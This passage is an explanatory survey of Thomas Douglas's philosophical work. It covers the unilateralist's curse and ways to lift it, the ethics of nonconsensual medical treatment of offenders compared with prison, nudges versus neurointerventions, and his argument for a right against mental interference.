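Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Other cases, such as that of *The Progressive*, are harder to judge. In 1979 the American magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functioned and published it, because its staff thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The main text also discusses leaks, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population.

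AI is not among the examples, nor does it come up in Douglas's chapter or his 2014 paper. Sandberg counts the unilateralist's curse among the FHI concepts that have become almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. Douglas's work on AI includes a ten-minute talk, *AI-ethics research at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics* (2019), and research on algorithms in sentencing and on online persuasion.

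### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which agents in such a situation should act alone less often, by just enough to remove the tendency. They described three ways to do this.

The agents can deliberate together, but they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after sharing everything they know. Sometimes they disagree about whether to share the information.

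Agents who can't communicate can discount their own estimates. A sensible bidder at an auction asks what the item is probably worth if her bid is the highest, and so bids less. Similarly, an agent should ask what the initiative is probably worth if she is the only one who favours it, since her decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how favourable an estimate should be before an agent acts on it, assuming that the true values of initiatives also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold is 0 for a single agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

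If four agents in this model all use the more cautious threshold of 1, the chance that any of them starts an initiative worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%, and the chance that any of them starts one worth +1 is still about 94%. But to calculate the threshold, each agent has to know roughly how many others there are and how reliable everyone's estimates are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could usually do this.

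The remaining option is to defer in action while keeping one's own opinion, or as they put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a silly rule helps, such as letting the tallest person decide. A majority vote is much better. With five agents and the same errors as before, the chances that an initiative goes ahead are:

| Rule | True value −1 | True value +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
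| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Agents can also defer to existing laws and customs, or set up a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. If no real vote is possible, an agent can imagine one and act only if she thinks she would win it.

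It is less obvious who should have a vote, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg left this question open. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought the initiative was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Such a vote would also exclude everyone else the initiative would affect.

### Objections

One objection is that fully rational agents would avoid the curse by discounting their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues largely agreed. Their working paper cites a 2012 report by Stuart Armstrong, also at FHI, on identical agents who share a goal and can't communicate. If these agents have found a strategy that does best when everyone uses it, none of them can do better by switching to another. The curse is therefore an avoidable mistake that people make when they take their own estimates at face value. This limits the claim, but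 it is still important because most people probably do make that mistake.

A more serious objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet, and many people think that would have been worse. The working paper also discussed Galileo, who on this principle should perhaps have obeyed the Church. Douglas, Bostrom and Sandberg called such implications embarrassing, and they dropped Galileo from the published version.

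They replied that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote, including members of the public who would have wanted to see the documents. This accounts for the example but weakens the principle, because someone determined to act can usually think of a group that would agree with him. Outsiders also don't know the secret, and nobody can tell them without giving it away. A note in the working paper suggests imagining how people would vote if they did know, but that again depends on the judgement of the person who wants to act.

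One possible objection to the principle is that acting alone has mostly done good, and that Ellsberg and Galileo are typical. Bostrom and colleagues thought this might be an illusion, because people may remember the successes better than the failures. But they also argued that the principle could survive even if the objection is right about the past. Most people used to defer too much to authority, and the curse may have helped by pushing in the other direction. If that deference has faded, the curse now does more harm than it used to. They suggested this has happened in science, where researchers win prizes for being original and for being first.

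If it hasn't, adopting the principle could make things worse. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other. Whether the principle is good advice in a particular field therefore depends on how strongly people there already hesitate to act alone. They did not try to measure that hesitation.

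## Medical interventions on offenders and the right against mental interference

In Douglas's papers on moral enhancement, Smith and James choose whether to take a drug, but offenders often have less choice. Criminal justice systems already use two kinds of neurointervention, according to *'If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence'* (2022). Courts in the UK can order offenders with an opioid addiction to take a substitute drug. In parts of the United States and Europe, sex offenders may have to take drugs that lower testosterone and reduce sexual desire, either as part of a sentence or as a condition of release. This treatment is often called chemical castration, and in May 2025 the UK government was considering making it mandatory for some sex offenders.

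*Treatment for Crime*, Douglas's collection with Birks, includes a survey by Christopher Chew, Douglas and Nadira Faber of other treatments that may follow. The survey covers drugs for attention deficit disorder, drugs that act on serotonin, changes to nutrition, and electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain. Such methods might prevent crime more humanely than prison does, but the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction* also points to a history of misguided and coercive brain surgery that was supposed to cure criminality.

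Most of the early debate was about offers, such as early release for a sex offender who agrees to injections. Critics argued that the offender had so little choice that his consent was not valid. Defenders replied that pressure does not always invalidate consent. Both sides usually assumed that the treatment would be wrong without valid consent.

### The comparison with prison

Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, asked why the state needs offenders' consent to inject them with a drug when it locks them up without their consent. He limited the question to injections that help with rehabilitation, and said he was not defending major surgery. He compared these injections with "minimal incarceration", which is better than most real prisons. Prisoners there can't move about or associate freely, but they are as safe and healthy as people outside and can still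 vote, study and see a lawyer.

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The state may subject some serious offenders to minimal incarceration without their consent.
2. It would be wrong to do this to innocent people, because they have rights to free movement and association.
3. Committing a serious crime must therefore deprive those rights of some of their force.
4. People also have a right to bodily integrity, which normally forbids injecting them without consent. Crime might weaken this right too.
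5. Anyone who thinks that it doesn't has to show that the right to bodily integrity is more robust, so that it takes a worse crime to weaken it.
6. The most promising arguments for this fail.

Douglas concluded that if minimal incarceration is permissible, it is doubtful that bodily integrity rules out injecting offenders without consent.

Most of the paper defends the last step. Douglas suspected that many people feel a forced injection is worse than prison only because they are more used to prison. He therefore looked for cases that don't involve crime. In one, Jill and Jane each have a new strain of Ebola. Only a three-month quarantine would stop Jill from infecting others, and only a safe injection would stop Jane. Both refuse. If bodily integrity were the more robust right, it should take a greater danger to justify injecting Jane than to justify confining Jill. Douglas thought this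 was far from clear, and his own intuition was that confining Jill would require the greater danger.

He then compared the harms of prison and medical interventions. Even a humane prison damages relationships, ends careers and restricts prisoners' sex lives, while many drugs have only minor side effects. An unwanted injection can also be humiliating, but millions of people are vaccinated under some pressure, with little sign that this distresses them as much as prison would.

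Another possibility is that injections threaten agency, a person's capacity to make and act on decisions, more than confinement does. Douglas replied that confinement also overrides what a person wants and can affect the mind. Solitary confinement, for example, may cause hallucinations. Some of these effects may occur without any reflection by the prisoner, much as a drug's effects do.

The paper doesn't show that compulsory treatment is right, since there may be other objections to it. But if Douglas is correct, showing that an offer of early release is coercive is not enough to show that the treatment is wrong.

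### Replies from Barn and Shaw

Gulzaar Barn and Elizabeth Shaw replied in *Neuroethics*, online in 2016 and in a 2019 issue. In *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?* (2016), Barn took Douglas to assume that two practices are equally permissible if they are equally harmful and equally threatening to agency. On that assumption, the state could do almost anything to offenders that was no worse than prison. Barn imagined a drug that makes a released offender sleep from 6pm to 6am, to keep him away from the drugs and gangs of his old night life. He would have more freedom than a prisoner, but most people would be uncomfortable about forcing the drug on him.

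Barn also doubted that prison is justified. People may accept it without good reason, and locking someone up may make rehabilitation harder. It is also unclear whether the drugs work, since some small controlled studies found less reoffending among sex offenders on testosterone-lowering drugs, while others found no significant effect. Even an effective treatment might increase the stigma that former prisoners face.

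In *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, Douglas (2016) answered that his conclusion was only conditional. He was unsure whether even minimal incarceration is permissible. He also denied the assumption about equal harm, because one right could be more robust than another for other reasons. He thought the sleeping drug more threatening to agency than prison because it stops the offender from exercising it. This is not very convincing, since he had written in 2014 that prisoners can't fully exercise their agency either.

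Douglas's better reply was that he had been discussing only the body, so a drug might still be wrong because of what it does to the mind. This protects the argument but makes it much narrower, because the purpose of giving a sex offender these drugs is to change his desires, and the injection is only the means.

Shaw offered the case of Joe, who sometimes loses consciousness while driving and lives in a remote cottage. It seems better to ban him from driving than to force him to have an injection that would keep him awake. Douglas agreed, but said that a driving ban is much less serious than prison and might not infringe Joe's right to free movement. Shaw also cited a study of Swiss psychiatric patients, who tended to prefer seclusion or physical restraint to forced medication. Douglas replied that they may have objected to the drugs' effects on their minds, or to side effects that were worse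 in 1981 than they are now. They were also already in hospital, so seclusion took away less of their freedom than prison takes from most people. He admitted he couldn't answer all of Shaw's criticisms.

One objection to forcing a mind-altering drug on an offender is that it expresses disrespect, because it implies that his moral motives need re-engineering. In *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives*, De Marco and Douglas (2021) reply that whether the treatment expresses disrespect depends on what message it is supposed to convey. Some of the possible messages are not always disrespectful, and treatment does not always express the others. In the remaining cases, they think the appeal to disrespect adds nothing to the case against treatment.

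### The same comparison in public health

In *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention*, Pugh and Douglas (2016) started from cases in which it seems right to treat people without consent to control an infectious disease. They identified five considerations that bear on whether such treatment is permissible, and argued that the same considerations make a plausible case for treating some serious offenders without consent.

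During the Covid-19 pandemic, English law allowed severe limits on movement under lockdown but put major obstacles in the way of compulsory treatment or vaccination. Douglas, Forsberg and Pugh (2020) argued in *Compulsory medical intervention versus external constraint in pandemic control* that if the restrictions on movement were justified, there was a case for being similarly permissive about medical compulsion. As with prison, a critic can accept the comparison and conclude that the restrictions were wrong too.

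### Nudges and the cafeteria spray

Anyone who objects to treating offenders because it interferes with their minds has to explain why changing someone's mind with a drug is worse than changing it in other ways. In his own chapter of *Treatment for Crime*, Douglas found this difficult to explain. Two papers from 2022 examine the same problem using nudges.

In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, Douglas (2022) compares two cafeterias that want their customers to eat better. One puts the healthy food at eye level. The other sprays the air with a safe drug that gives people a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Most people would object more to the spray. A common defence of the first cafeteria's nudge is that some food has to be at eye level anyway, so the staff are only replacing one influence with another of the same kind.

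Douglas pointed out that the same is true of the spray. Body chemistry always affects what people want. Thirst, for example, depends partly on the hormone angiotensin II. The spray therefore replaces one set of chemical influences with another. It is a deliberate attempt to push people towards different food, but so is the nudge. The drug could also be so weak that its effect feels much like an ordinary appetite.

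A defender of nudges might answer that only the spray interferes with the customers' bodies. Douglas replied that the right to bodily integrity probably rests on a deeper right, such as a right to personal autonomy, which critics think nudges also infringe. The usual answer to those critics is that people know nudges exist and can easily avoid them, and that nudges don't exploit people's irrationality. The first two points could also apply to the spray, since the government could tell people about it and they could eat elsewhere.

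Douglas did not conclude that the spray is harmless. Defenders of nudges can accept the spray, admit that some nudges wrong people, find a relevant difference between the two, or simply insist that there is one. His other paper, *If Nudges Treat their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, makes a similar argument in response to Andreas Schmidt and Neil Levy. Schmidt had denied that nudges subvert people's rationality, and Levy had argued that nudges give people reasons. Douglas thinks that both defences extend to some neurointerventions. These arguments are equally useful to opponents of nudges and supporters of neurointerventions.

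### The argument of *Protecting Minds*

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that people have a right against mental interference, much like the more familiar right against bodily interference. One of his two arguments for this right starts from cases. He sets out an argument of this kind in detail in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024).

Suppose your housemate Lucien has been a little gloomy and won't see a counsellor. While he is asleep, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain, which cheers him up for a week. You seem to have wronged him, but his lack of consent doesn't explain why on its own, because complimenting a stranger's clothes also changes his mood without his permission, and that isn't wrong. Some right must explain why you needed Lucien's consent but not the stranger's.

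Stimulating Lucien's brain still seems wrong if a brain tumour causes his gloom and he has no control over it anyway, so the wrong may not lie in reducing his control over himself. It also seems wrong if a barista has been putting a gloom-inducing drug in his coffee. His mood was then already the result of interference, so the wrong may not lie in making it less independent of other people. In the last version, the barista's drug makes Lucien gloomy only in dreams about clouds, which he never remembers, and the stimulation makes the dreams a little more pleasant. Even this seems mildly wrong to Douglas, although it doesn't affect Lucien's waking thoughts, so interference with autonomous or rational thinking may not explain the wrong either.

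This is wrong partly because you interfered with his body. But Douglas thinks the wrong would be less serious, or at least different, if the current changed his brain just as much without affecting his mind. A right against mental interference explains the difference.

The argument relies heavily on the dream case. Someone who sees nothing wrong in that case beyond the electrodes has little reason to accept the conclusion. In 2014, Douglas warned that intuitions about injections and prison might only reflect what people are used to. The same might be true of intuitions about the dream case, since few people are used to having their dreams adjusted.

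Some philosophers think a diary or smartphone can be part of a person's mind, so tearing a page out of a diary might infringe the right against mental interference. Douglas is willing to accept this, but adds that the right could instead cover only the parts of the mind that are not in external objects.

The book's other argument is that, in the words of its abstract, owning ourselves implies owning our minds, and this implies a right against interference with them. The 2024 article had left open why people have the right, and self-ownership offers an answer. But self-ownership is controversial, and people who reject it would have to rely on the cases.

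### What counts as interference

The 2024 article used a deliberately narrow test, under which changing someone's mind by purely physical means is enough for interference. Douglas recognised that this test might miss some cases. Cheering up the sleeping Lucien by playing a sound he unconsciously associates with good news would work psychologically, yet it would seem just as much an interference. But a test that covered every influence that bypasses reasoning might imply that people act wrongly by wearing perfume on a date.

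According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the book holds that an action infringes the right against mental interference if it significantly changes someone's mental states through a process that is insensitive to the reasons bearing on the change. The clearest examples are neurointerventions without consent. Subliminal images and conditioning can also infringe the right. One example of conditioning is the use of loot boxes, which give computer game players random rewards.

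Douglas (2026), in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, illustrates the test with a case in which somebody slips a mood-boosting drug into your coffee when you are feeling down. The drug works whether or not you have anything to be cheerful about, so the process is insensitive to reasons. A friend who cheered you up by telling you good news would be giving you a reason to feel better, and would not be interfering with your mind.

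Whether the change is significant is harder to decide. Douglas thinks this may depend on how important the gloom was. A mental state can be important because many others depend on it, or because the person identifies with it. He is not sure whether the interference would be worse if being less gloomy also led you to develop a passion for model trains. The cafeteria spray is also a difficult case, because it is clearly insensitive to reasons, but a mild desire for vegetables at one lunch may not be significant.

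An action can meet both parts of the test and still be permissible. According to the 2024 article, a person can waive the right by consenting, or forfeit it, as an attacker forfeits the right not to be restrained. Douglas also treats rights in that article as *pro tanto*, meaning they always count against an action but other considerations can outweigh them.

### Offenders and rival accounts

At the end of the 2014 paper, Douglas said that the most promising reply to his own argument was to appeal to a right to mental integrity, though he thought it unclear whether such a right existed. He has since defended one, which makes compulsory chemical castration look harder to justify, because the treatment is meant to change an offender's desires and does so regardless of the offender's own reasons.

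But this doesn't settle whether the state needs consent. If crime can weaken the rights to free movement and association, it might also weaken the right against mental interference. To show that consent is needed, one would have to show that this right is more robust. Prison may also infringe it, if confinement changes prisoners' minds in ways that don't involve reasons. Douglas's two positions are therefore compatible, and in June 2025 he still asked in the title of a blog post whether chemical castration always needs consent.

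Other philosophers and lawyers understand mental integrity as control over one's own mind. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025) quotes Andrea Lavazza's definition, "the individual's mastery of his mental states", and discusses a similar view from Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel. The tumour case is a problem for these accounts, since Lucien had no control to lose. Their defenders could reply that he has a right to decide what happens to his mood even if he can't change it himself. Douglas would then ask why brain stimulation would violate that right but compliments would not.

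Douglas doesn't think control is unimportant. In a 2026 chapter, he and Emma Dore-Horgan defend a moral right to acquire control over one's thoughts.

### Prediction and digital influence

The tools that courts use to predict reoffending can be racially biased, and a common safeguard is to leave race out of the data. *Learning to Discriminate* (2022), by Benjamin Davies and Douglas, examines whether this works for tools that use machine learning. The "perfect proxy" problem is that such a tool might find a combination of other facts that tracks race exactly. It could then treat people just as it would if it had data on their race.

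Douglas's papers with Mitchell on persuasion and manipulation are about influences that the right against mental interference may not cover. Rational persuasion works by giving people reasons, so when it is wrong, something other than a violation of that right must explain why. Douglas also distinguishes manipulation from mental interference. A neuroscientist who secretly stimulated someone's brain to give them a true and reasonable belief would interfere with their mind but, on some accounts, would not manipulate them.

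The Oxford Martin Programme on Decarceration, which looks for alternatives to prison, returns to the premise of the 2014 paper. Douglas wrote in 2016 that it would not surprise or disappoint him if even minimal incarceration turned out to be impermissible. If it were, his conditional conclusion would still hold, but it would no longer give any reason to think that the state may treat offenders without their consent.
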